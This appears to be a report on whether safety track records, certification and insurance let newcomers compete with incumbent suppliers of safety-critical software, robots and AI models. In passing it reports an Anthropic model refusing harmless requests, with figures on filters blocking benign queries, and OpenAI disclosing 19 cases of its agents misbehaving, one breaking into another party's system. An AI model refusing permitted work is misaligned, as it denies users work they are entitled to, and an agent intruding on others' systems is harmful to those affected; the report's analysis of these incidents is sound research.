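Software failures depend less on time than on what the software has to deal with, so software that has handled the same few situations a million times has been tested much less than its hours suggest. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines this problem using a nuclear power plant's protection system. It finds that treating tests as independent and alike can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software with an undesirably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of similar tests. The paper calculates more cautious bounds that allow for an assessor's doubts,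 and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies similar methods to self-driving vehicles.

### Giving credit for safety work

A supplier's safety work could count as evidence alongside its software's hours of operation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes that an assessor first judge how likely the software is to be free of faults, given how it was developed, and then update that judgement as the software runs without failure. The development work can be extensive. For example, the aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software.

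Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a newcomer's software has no dangerous faults, and assumes the worst about how often it would fail if it had one. After one year without a dangerous failure, the chance of a second such year is at least 97%. If the assessor had started out only 50% sure, the chance would be at least 83%. If the assessor had started with no confidence, there would be no guaranteed minimum.

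This depends on how many future hours the assessor wants to predict relative to past ones, so 10 units give the same result as 1,000 when the period predicted is as long as the one observed. The method doesn't replace a long record, because if the newcomer extrapolates from one clean year to the next 34, the guarantee drops to 91%, barely above the 90% it started from. That 90% is also a matter of judgement, and the paper proposes experiments to check whether such judgements hold up. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) makes cautious predictions by finding the worst case across many possible starting beliefs. Methods like these are probably the best statistical hope for a careful newcomer, because they let an assessor reward what the newcomer did before its first sale.

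### Software that learns

The assumption that every unit runs the same version is harder to sustain with AI. If a supplier with 1,000 units retrains its model every month and each version needs its own record, each version accumulates at most about 730,000 operating hours. Even with no failures, the supplier could never demonstrate a failure rate below about one in 240,000 hours. Demonstrating a rate of one in a million hours within the month would take more than 4,000 units. Frequent updates therefore make an incumbent's old record useless as proof, but make a large fleet even more valuable.

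IEC 61508 already requires an analysis of how any differences between the old and new operating environments could affect a proven-in-use claim. A supplier may find it harder to show that a small update leaves most of the record valid for a neural network than for ordinary code. An engineer who changes one line of code can usually trace what else it affects, but retraining a network may change its behaviour in places that nobody thought to check.

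Operating conditions are also harder to specify for a camera system that recognises people than for a light curtain, which only has to detect a broken beam. The camera system has to work in low light and recognise people who are wearing unfamiliar clothing or crouching behind a pallet. A year of operation around the same 50 employees is weak evidence of how reliably it would recognise a visitor.

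ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI. A supplier can put AI inside a safety function, surround AI-controlled equipment with conventional safety functions, or use AI to help design safety functions. The second use greatly reduces the need to prove the AI reliable. If a certified light curtain can always stop a robot arm, the AI that moves the arm can be new, unproven and updated every week. The AI may still drop many of the parts it picks up, but the buyer can discover that within a day. However, this approach requires keeping people and robots apart, which defeats much of the purpose of a robot meant to work among people.

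TR 5469 provides information rather than requirements, and the standards bodies are turning it into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. The scope in the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, covers the same three uses. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

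### Europe's rules for learned safety functions

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace the current directive. It singles out safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that a third party must assess these components, so manufacturers can't self-certify them.

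It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before it goes on sale. Intertek (2025) thinks it does, because such a model evolved during training and its behaviour remains hard to predict. On that reading, most machine-learning safety components would need outside assessment. Intertek sells certification services, so it stands to gain from this broad reading, but a cautious manufacturer would also plan for it.

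The rules address several weaknesses in operating history. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and learning must not change its settings in ways that could create a hazard. Its software-based safety systems must be able to record data about their decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. Machines must also be able to keep a log of safety software versions for five years.

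Data like this could make an excellent track record, since it would show which version ran and what it decided. But the law requires these records only so that manufacturers can show that they comply when an authority asks. It doesn't give a factory the right to see them when choosing between two suppliers.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, the requirements for high-risk AI in the AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those developed under the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated this October, lists only one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

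Trade unions dislike the change. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes and keeps no record that would explain why. They fear that workers will be less protected until the new requirements take effect, and that those requirements will be weaker than the old ones.

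The second fear seems overstated. The same law postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery before then anyway. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in the meantime. The fear of weaker rules is harder to dismiss, because nobody has seen the final text. Industry associations had also asked for at least two more years before third-party assessment of AI safety components became compulsory, according to the ETUC, the union confederation that opposed them. The July law did not change the January 2027 date.

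### One shift at a Siemens factory

In April 2026 Siemens and the British start-up Humanoid announced a trial of a wheeled humanoid robot at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) reports that the robot worked on its own for just over eight hours, moved 60 containers an hour, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

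That is about 480 attempts and up to 48 failures, or up to one every ten minutes. This is impressive for a new kind of machine, and a buyer could soon find out whether it had improved. To show that fewer than one move in 1,000 fails, the robot would need 3,000 successful moves in a row, which would take 50 hours.

The robot's success rate is almost no evidence that it won't injure anyone, because a dropped container is rarely a dangerous failure. An eight-hour shift without a dangerous failure would show only that such failures happen less than about once every 2 hours 40 minutes. Reaching 3 million hours would take 375,000 of these shifts, or more than 1,000 years at one a day.

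Higher success rates don't close this gap. Xiaomi has reported a 98% success rate in assembly work, according to All About Industries' *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly*. It also trained a robotics model on 100,000 hours of operational data. That is a lot of training data, but it is only a thirtieth of the hours the proof requires, even if every hour had been free of danger. Xiaomi also uses data from its own factories in development, which should improve its robots, but each improved version would need a new operating record.

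### How newcomers get into factories

The demand for proof has not kept smaller companies out of the whole industry. About 98% of European machinery companies are small or medium-sized, according to the Machinery Regulation. A small machine builder can buy certified safety components from an established maker, so it doesn't need millions of operating hours of its own. The demand for proof is likely to be a bigger barrier for a company that wants to make those components.

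Makers of humanoid robots have found other ways into factories. Metalworking News' *Mercedes-Benz accelerates the transformation of its production network* describes how the carmaker, which has used industrial robots since the 1970s, tested robots from Apptronik, a company founded in 2016. The robots carried parts to the production line and made initial quality checks, jobs in which a mistake usually does little harm. Mercedes-Benz also agreed to invest more than €10 million in Apptronik. In Shapiro's model of reputation, a newcomer has to fund its own unprofitable early period. Mercedes-Benz helped to fund Apptronik's, and will share in the gains if Apptronik succeeds. Torka's *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany* announces a pilot in Leipzig, following one at BMW's American plant in Spartanburg.

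These pilots show that large manufacturers will try new suppliers, at least for a new kind of machine. They are weak evidence about whether manufacturers would switch suppliers, because the robots took on extra tasks and didn't replace an established supplier's safety controls.

Replacing those controls on an existing machine can require legal work as well as technical work. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change that the manufacturer didn't plan for counts as substantial if it increases the danger and requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must have the machine's compliance assessed again, although they needn't repeat tests on parts of a larger installation that the change doesn't affect. A manufacturer can include its own future software updates in its original risk assessment. That assessment is unlikely to cover a rival's replacement controller, so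 a factory may find it easier to accept the incumbent's update than to install a newcomer's controller, even if the newcomer's is better.

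## How customers choose and leave AI model providers

An insurer's software can send its next request to a different AI model, whereas a factory may keep a safety controller for decades. If customers can leave that easily, a provider has good reason to protect its reputation. Whether this rewards investment in safety depends on why customers leave. So far they have switched quickly when a better or cheaper model came out, and there is little sign that they have switched because of safety.

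### Who buys from whom

Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed executives at 100 of the world's largest companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reported in January that 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models for real work rather than tests, and 44% used Anthropic's. In November, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) put Anthropic's share of business spending on APIs at 55%, up from 40% a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

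So each investor found that the company it had invested in was ahead. Both findings could be right, because the reports are about nine months apart, and one counts companies while the other counts dollars. Wang and colleagues also warn that they didn't pick their sample at random and that it may lean towards companies further along with AI.

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, has data on businesses' payments to AI providers rather than their opinions. It counts a business as a provider's customer if the business pays that provider any amount during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports a sample of more than 85,000 American businesses. Technology firms make up a large part of the sample, and many of the biggest companies don't use Ramp to manage their expenses.

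The table combines monthly figures from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*; VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026); Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026); Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026); and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) by Kharazian, Ramp's economist.

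| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|--|--|--|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| May 2026 | 41% | 39% |
| July 2026 | almost 44% | about 40% |
| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| September 2026 | 43.7% | 40.6% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Anthropic and OpenAI each gained almost seven points between April and May. That looks more like a change in how Ramp counts than a rush of customers, so it isn't safe to compare figures from before and after it. But Anthropic had already more than doubled its share in the six months to April, while OpenAI lost only 3.5 points, so most of Anthropic's growth did not come from OpenAI's lost share.

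New entrants can still gain customers. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok models, increased its share of Ramp's businesses from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. Kharazian credits a good coding product, a popular agent and an "immense compute advantage". Small start-ups lack that compute advantage, so SpaceXAI's rise is no more encouraging for them than Anthropic's was.

Small suppliers seem to do best where buyers can check the work. Menlo Ventures finds that companies founded around AI take 96% of spending on AI coding products, whereas older software companies take 91% in IT and 68% in human resources. Shapiro's model would predict this, since a newcomer loses less while earning trust when customers discover quality quickly. The difference may also arise because personnel systems are harder to replace than coding tools. But Wang and colleagues found that Microsoft's GitHub Copilot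 still led in coding at the large companies they surveyed.

Counting businesses also hides how unequally they spend. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies in Ramp's data. Firms in that top 1% spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median firm. In *AI交易裂缝扩大*, the Chinese journalist 许 cites another data company's lower estimate that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers provided 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier.

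These big spenders are mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical services firms, and engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can classify. Programmers therefore have the most influence on a provider's income. They notice ordinary failures soonest, but they have no particular reason to ask about rare events, such as a flood that a claims assistant has to handle.

### Why leaving is easy

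Most providers' APIs work in much the same way. The customer's software sends text and gets text back, so a programmer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. OpenRouter, a service for developers, offers hundreds of models through one connection. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* pointed out that OpenAI's coding agent did the same tasks as Anthropic's for less, and called the cost of switching between models "minimal".

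Contracts do little to stop customers from leaving. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of the year came from business customers who paid by use. It also reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the next three months at $16.8 billion, so those contracted sales equaled about two months of revenue.

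Many customers can try a new provider without leaving their current one. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 81% of companies were using or testing models from at least three developers, up from 68% less than a year before. Ramp's October figures imply something similar for smaller firms. 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), or half of those paying for AI, paid both.

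In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian offered two explanations when the overlap was 16%, double the figure a year earlier. Different teams may prefer different models, or companies may be trying out a second supplier before settling on one. If companies are trying out a second supplier, the overlap should shrink as they settle. By the same arithmetic, it was at least 28% in July, so it hadn't shrunk by October.

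Customers can compare two suppliers much more easily if they use both. Suppose an insurer with a million calls a year sends a random 5% of them to a second provider and counts how many claims it later has to correct from each provider. Those 50,000 calls are enough to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 1.2%. Hörner found that competition disciplines suppliers only when customers know enough about the alternatives. This test would give the insurer that knowledge, but it would reveal almost nothing about failures that happen once in a million calls.

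Consumers are even less attached to their providers. In a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the economists Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao studied anonymous American card payments up to April 2026. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that their main sample covered 82 million people, of whom 2.9% paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI that month. Depending on the provider, only 20% to 45% of subscribers were still paying a year later, which is equivalent to losing 6% to 13% of them every month. By comparison, CrowdStrike kept about 97% of its subscription revenue after crashing its customers' computers.

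Switching rose around major model releases, which suggests that people were chasing better products. The study excludes companies' accounts, and a person can cancel a monthly plan far more easily than an insurer can rebuild a claims line. (Yao is a paid consultant to Fiserv, the company that supplied the card data, and says it did not direct the research.)

### What ties a customer down

Switching models in a program takes minutes, but it can take much longer to get the new model working as well as the old one. An insurer may have spent months writing instructions that make one model ask for the policy number first and stop it from promising a payout. Another model may follow the same instructions differently, so the insurer has to test and rewrite them. Wang and colleagues found that many of OpenAI's customers kept its older models because these "work well enough", and concluded that switching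 costs were rising.

The 65% of companies in their survey that preferred incumbents cited trust, ease of purchase and compatibility with existing systems. This preference was for AI applications, such as Microsoft's, not for model providers. It also does not prove that the established products are better. In an earlier survey by the same firm, software developers' satisfaction with Microsoft's Copilot fell sharply after they tried Cursor, a newer rival.

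An agent platform can make it even harder for a customer to switch providers. This software controls the order of an agent's steps, which files and programs the agent may use, and what happens if a step fails. An insurer that builds its platform with one provider's tools may have to rebuild it to use another provider's models.

Marshall reports that when VentureBeat surveyed organisations in August 2026, 52 of the 75 with OpenAI's platform (69%) had made it their primary one, compared with 17 of the 45 with Anthropic's (38%). By this measure OpenAI's customers are more committed, even though more of Ramp's businesses pay Anthropic than pay OpenAI.

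That gap is too large to be due to chance in a small sample, but the survey has other weaknesses. Its 169 respondents chose to take part and were mostly from mid-sized companies outside the technology industry. The leading platform also changed with every wave, from Microsoft in the spring to Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Companies don't rebuild their agents every month, so different people must have been answering. Only 16% of respondents named lock-in as their main concern about letting a model provider run this layer, but 28% named inflexibility across models and tools, which is much the same worry.

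Providers also offer discounts to customers who commit to spending a minimum amount. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving business customers towards multi-year contracts that they can't cancel, in exchange for lower prices.

Suppose an insurer commits to spending $1 million a year for three years with an AI provider. Before signing, it would choose a rival that offered equally good work for $900,000. A year later, it owes the $1 million whether or not it uses the service, so switching to the rival would add $900,000 a year to its costs. It would switch only if the rival's work were worth at least $900,000 a year more to it. Until the contract ends, the provider can let quality fall considerably before the insurer would leave.

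Commitments can also give rivals a chance to win business. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, both companies discount usage that customers buy in advance, but Anthropic is strict about discounts on usage beyond that, while OpenAI is more flexible. Customers can take any work beyond their commitment to a rival, and fast-growing customers have a lot of it.

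Growth can also conceal how many customers leave. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June, before the prospectus, that the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were now spending at least 40% more in total, even counting those who had left as spending nothing. If customers responsible for a tenth of the earlier spending had moved to rivals, the rest would have needed to spend 56% more to produce a 40% increase overall. A provider whose customers are increasing their spending this quickly could lose a lot of business over a safety failure and still report excellent results.

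### Refusals by Claude Fable 5

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public, mainly because of its hacking abilities. Two months later it released Fable, which Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes as a version of Mythos with safety guardrails. Some users reportedly went to OpenAI after Fable 5 refused harmless requests.

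Agents make the problem worse because they send many requests in one job. In Kelly and colleagues' test of a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, filters blocked 1.6% of attempts at harmless questions. If refusals occurred at random at that rate, an agent that made 50 requests would have a 55% chance of at least one refusal. But refusals cluster around subjects such as computer security and biology, so a company that looks for flaws in software might encounter them constantly, while an insurer's claims assistant might never encounter one.

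Ramp's figures don't show many businesses leaving Anthropic because of refusals. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose from 41% in May, before Fable's release, to almost 44% in July, after it, while the share paying OpenAI rose by about a point. But a company that moved nine-tenths of its work to OpenAI would still count as an Anthropic customer, so spending is a better guide to switching. Marshall reports that spending on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter overtook spending on Anthropic's in the week of 7 September, for the first time since February 2024. Developers frustrated by refusals in June could have switched the same day, so the September change probably had other causes as well.

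According to Kitson, Ramp's economist Kharazian said in August that Fable had struggled because of its price and the legal requirements on storing data, and that developers liked OpenAI's latest products. Anthropic had told Fable's users that it would keep their data for 30 days. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter to data storage, three unpopular versions of its Opus model and an impressive new model from OpenAI. Neither Kharazian nor Mowshowitz lists refusals as a cause.

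The complaint about storage may still be partly about safety. If stored conversations help a provider catch people who misuse a model, the storage rule protects outsiders, but an insurer whose callers describe injuries and give bank details would dislike it anyway.

### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). If customers punish unsafe developers, OpenAI should have lost some customers.

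Businesses did not leave OpenAI in numbers that Ramp could detect. OpenAI's share of businesses rose slightly in September and held steady in October. Its customers' spending on tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers charge, grew 2.1% in October, compared with 0.5% at Anthropic. October's figures are better evidence than the gains Kitson reported in August, because customers can't respond to an incident until they hear about it. But half of October had passed by the time the count reached 19, and a company with a committed contract couldn't have left so soon.

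A small customer response could also be hidden in the data. If one in 50 of OpenAI's customers had left over the incidents, its share would have dropped by 0.8 points. Its share rose by that much between August and September, so a popular new model could easily have offset the loss.

Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 points in October, but SpaceXAI's rose by twice as much, and Kharazian doesn't attribute SpaceXAI's gain to caution. Anthropic's gain therefore may not show that customers were moving to a more careful company, though supporters of a "race to the top" might see it that way.

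A customer has sensible reasons to stay. An agent that broke into somebody else's system did the insurer no harm. The customer also can't conclude much from nineteen cases without knowing how many jobs the agents did, or how often rivals' agents misbehaved without anyone publishing it. A developer that reports its failures will look worse than one that doesn't. If customers left over every disclosure, developers would disclose less, and buyers would have even less information. Customers would do best to punish a high rate of serious incidents but not the reporting of them, and for that they need figures that every provider compiles in the same way.

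### Separating safety from everything else

OpenAI and Anthropic changed so much in the middle of 2026 that no market-share figure can show the effect of safety by itself.

| Possible cause | What happened | Provider it probably helped |
|--|--|--|
| Price | OpenAI cut the prices of two models by up to 80% in late July | OpenAI |
| Capability | Developers liked OpenAI's new models and disliked several versions of Opus | OpenAI |
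| Availability | Anthropic ran short of computing power and limited usage | OpenAI |
| Data storage | Anthropic kept Fable users' data for 30 days | OpenAI |
| Refusals | Fable 5's filters blocked some harmless requests | OpenAI |
| Misbehaving agents | OpenAI published 19 cases | Anthropic |

Customers were concerned about price. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that companies were starting to notice how much they were spending on Claude. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% said that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. OpenAI's price cuts, reported by 许, came a few weeks later. By October, an index of what customers actually pay, which 许 also cites, put Anthropic's price per unit of text at 83 cents and OpenAI's at 45 cents.

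Customers may be paying Anthropic extra for trust, but they may also be buying more of its most powerful models. The index for Anthropic was above $1.70 in mid-September, and the amount customers will pay for trust is unlikely to have halved in a few weeks.

Lower prices don't guarantee a model more customers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that many businesses were sensitive to cost, but that cheaper Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Menlo Ventures estimates that openly available models account for 19% of business usage but only 4% of spending, which makes them less than a fifth as expensive per unit of usage as other models. Share of usage and share of spending can therefore move in opposite directions, and headlines about switching often leave unclear which one changed.

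Falling prices could weaken the incentive to be careful. In the running example, a price of $10.40 is just enough to keep a developer honest. If competition pushed the price down to $10.10 while costs stayed the same, honest work would earn 10 cents a period, worth $1 today, while skimping once would save $4. Anthropic still had plenty to lose in the first half of 2026. Kahn reports that serving its customers cost $2.4 billion, about 15% of revenue, although it spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research. According to Mowshowitz, it was also taking in more cash than it spent, well ahead of its earlier forecasts.

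Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business adoption around the time it was having service problems, even though availability should matter a great deal to anyone who values reliability. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*, a news summary from May, noted that a shortage of computing power had recently degraded Anthropic's service, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says that new usage limits frustrated many of its customers. If customers will put up with interruptions to get a more capable model, a provider can't count on them to pay for safeguards they never notice.

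Researchers could learn more by comparing groups of customers. A price cut affects all customers, but filters against hacking affect security companies much more than insurers. If security companies cut their spending on Fable by 12% after its release and insurers cut theirs by 5%, refusals could plausibly explain the seven-point difference. To study the response to OpenAI's incidents, researchers could compare companies that let OpenAI's agents act inside their systems with those that only use its models to draft text.

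OpenRouter may have the most direct evidence of why customers switch models, because it passes on their requests and the models' answers. If a customer sends a refused request to another company's model a minute later, it is fairly clear that the refusal prompted the switch. An experiment, conveniently run as part of a survey such as VentureBeat's, could also ask buyers to choose between imaginary suppliers that differed only in price, speed, accuracy or number of published incidents.

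### Does a good record carry over to the next model?

Customers often adopt a new model before anyone can know much about it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. By January, 75% of the Anthropic customers in Wang and colleagues' survey had it or the slightly older Sonnet 4.5 in production. They must have relied on their own tests, the developer's name or excitement. 46% of OpenAI's customers had its newest model in production.

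How much customers should rely on a developer's name depends on why models differ in reliability. Part of a model's reliability comes from habits that the developer keeps from one version to the next, such as how thoroughly it tests. The rest is specific to each version. Let *s* be the share of the variation in reliability between models that comes from the developer, and suppose a customer knows exactly how reliable *k* earlier versions were. If the version-specific parts are independent of each other, this record reduces the customer's uncertainty about the next version, measured as variance, by a fraction *ks*²/(1 + (*k* − 1)*s*).

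| Variation due to the developer | After 1 version | After 3 versions | After 10 versions |
|--|--|--|--|
| 20% | 4% | 9% | 14% |
| 50% | 25% | 38% | 45% |
| 90% | 81% | 87% | 89% |

A developer's track record, however long, can never remove more than *s* of the uncertainty about a new model, where *s* is the share of variation common to all the developer's versions. If half of the variation is specific to each version, half of the uncertainty returns with every release, and an incumbent with ten good models has only a small advantage over an entrant with three.

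Nobody seems to have measured *s*. Menlo Ventures calls Opus 4.5 a turning point for AI agents, but Mowshowitz says that people disliked versions 4.7, 4.8 and 5. One well-regarded version didn't guarantee that later ones would be liked, which suggests a low *s*. But three disappointments in a row look more like a persistent problem at the developer than bad luck, which suggests a higher *s*. Mowshowitz is also describing opinions, and people may dislike a reliable model for other reasons.

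The risk that a new version will be worse may help keep providers careful. In the earlier example, an insurer thought there was a 5% chance each quarter that its supplier had been replaced by one that was equally likely to be careful or careless. If frequent new models raised that chance to 20%, the insurer could never start a quarter more than 90% sure that its supplier was careful. One bad quarter would then lower the value of a batch by $1.50, three times what it costs to switch. The insurer would be more likely to leave after a bad quarter, so a provider that wanted to keep it would have to test every release.

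Customers who distrust a new version can stay with the old one for as long as the provider offers it. They keep a model whose record they have checked themselves, but they miss any improvements, including better safeguards. Eventually the provider retires the old model, as Google did with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

An insurer can carry over some of the evidence itself by keeping 3,000 settled claims for which it knows the right answers and testing every new version on them before switching. A perfect score would suggest an error rate below about one in 1,000 on similar claims. The insurer could test an entrant's model on the same claims for little more than the price of the tokens, so the entrant wouldn't need years of its own history to be considered. The insurer would have to keep the claims secret, or suppliers could train their models on them.

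Old claims are less useful for testing an agent that acts. The caller in a recorded call can't respond if the new model asks a different question, and a settled claim can't show what an agent would do with access to a payment system that the old model never had. To judge those risks, customers need to know how the developer tests new abilities before release. Few can find this out for themselves, though OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies.

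## Whether third-party proof opens the market

A start-up can't show an insurer years of satisfied customers, but it can let a third party test its product. If buyers accept the results in place of a track record, a careful newcomer could compete much sooner. How much sooner depends on what the test covers, how much it costs and who chooses the tester.

### What a certificate is worth

Certification is a third party's statement that a product or supplier meets a published standard. It is useful to a buyer only if careless suppliers tend not to get certified. In an earlier example, an insurer had a good quarter 95% of the time with a careful supplier and 70% of the time with a careless one. Each good quarter therefore multiplies the odds that the supplier is careful by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36.

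Suppose a certifier passes 95% of careful suppliers and 10% of careless ones. A pass multiplies the odds that a supplier is careful by 9.5, slightly more than seven good quarters in a row would. An insurer that started at even odds would be 90% sure the supplier was careful before the supplier had handled any claims. But if the certifier passed 60% of careless suppliers, a pass would be only as strong evidence as about a quarter and a half of good service.

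Getting certified takes about the same work whether a supplier has ten customers or ten thousand. According to the consultancy Elevate's *ISO 42001 Certification*, most organisations need four to nine months to obtain ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. If it takes six months and occupies two employees who each cost $150,000 a year, the supplier spends $150,000 before it pays an auditor. That is 30% of revenue for a start-up with sales of $500,000 in those six months, but less than 0.001% for Anthropic, which took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. Even if Anthropic needed a hundred times as much work, the cost would be under 0.1% of its revenue.

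A newcomer might still gain by buying a certificate if it plans to operate at a large enough scale. In the running example, a newcomer aiming at 100,000 batches a period stood to lose about $8 million if customers rarely noticed good work, far more than the $150,000 price of a convincing certificate. A newcomer aiming at 1,000 batches would lose only $80,000, which is less than the certificate costs. This assumes that the certificate replaces a track record. If insurers ask for both, the newcomer pays for the certificate and takes the loss as well.

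### A badge on eBay

In September 2009 eBay's British site began putting a "Top Rated Seller" badge on the listings of sellers who met its standards. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2014) used the badge to measure how much a certificate adds to sales. It compared each seller's listings with and without the badge, because better sellers probably sell more anyway. eBay reviewed sellers on the 20th of every month, so a seller could be offering the same phone case, under the same title and at the same price, without a badge one day and with it the next. The study used 16.3 million matched listings from about 22,800 sellers.

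eBay listings without the badge sold 27% of the time, and the badge added 2.2 percentage points. Part of this increase came from eBay showing badged items more prominently in search results. After allowing for that, the badge raised the chance of a sale by about 7%, as much as cutting the price of a typical item by about 89p.

Sellers with short records gained the most from the badge. Its effect was 45% larger for a seller at the 25th percentile of customer feedback than for one at the 75th. Buyers could already judge the second seller from its feedback, so they learned less from the badge.

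The badge also helped sellers more in categories where few had it. When the share of badged listings in a category rose by ten percentage points, sellers without a badge became 0.4 percentage points less likely to make a sale, and the drop was nearly twice as large for sellers who already had one. Good sellers therefore stood to gain if their rivals failed to qualify.

Elfenbein and colleagues suggest that certification may help good newcomers to grow. To earn the eBay badge they studied, a seller needed at least 100 transactions or £2,000 of sales in the past year, and 98% positive feedback. The badge summarised a seller's track record, including very low ratings that eBay could trace to individual sales but buyers couldn't. Half the sellers in the matched sample made more than 200 sales a quarter. The study shows that a certificate can help a small seller catch up with a large one, but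 nobody could use this badge to make a first sale.

The sums were also small. Elfenbein and colleagues estimate that the badge brought in about £1,110 of extra revenue per certified seller in its first year, which would have paid for only a few days of an auditor's time. eBay assessed sellers itself and gave badge holders discounts of up to 20% on its fees, whereas AI suppliers usually have to pay for their own certificates.

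### Two certificates for AI suppliers

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how a company governs its AI, such as who is responsible for it and how the company assesses risks. Tamura's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* presents the certificate as a way to signal "ethical, trustworthy, and accountable AI governance" to customers and regulators. A start-up can obtain it without a long sales history if it can afford the work. But an insurer learns little from the certificate about how often a claims assistant would record the wrong vehicle. A functional-safety certificate for a light curtain comes with a limit on dangerous failures per hour, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent limit for everyday mistakes or catastrophes.

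AIUC-1, launched in 2025, goes further by testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, wrote it for suppliers of AI agents. It has more than 50 requirements. An outside auditor checks the supplier's documents and controls, and AIUC tests the agent. According to the security firm Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, the tests cover over 5,000 scenarios in which someone tries to make the agent misbehave. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, which suits a product that changes often.

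This is much closer to what an insurer wants to know, and a newcomer can get it fairly quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped develop the standard, says it usually takes four to eight weeks. But the scenarios are deliberate attacks, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how often the agent garbles an honest caller's claim.

AIUC-1 is weaker on severe risks. Its requirements on society include preventing catastrophic misuse, but CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says the task is to "implement or document" safeguards. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* warns buyers that documents alone can satisfy some of these requirements, and advises them to ask what testing supported the certificate. They should also ask which agent and which version of the model the auditor examined, because AIUC-1 doesn't define an agent and the supplier decides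 what to submit. Otherwise, an insurer could buy a claims assistant because of a certificate that covers only the supplier's scheduling tool.

### When insurance rewards safety work

Insurance can compensate customers when a product fails, which a certificate can't. A start-up too small to make a credible promise of compensation can buy a policy from an underwriter that backs the promise. AIUC sells such policies to AI suppliers that pass its tests. The supplier pays the premium, and the customer has less reason to worry about the supplier's finances. This could remove one of the incumbent's main advantages in contract negotiations.

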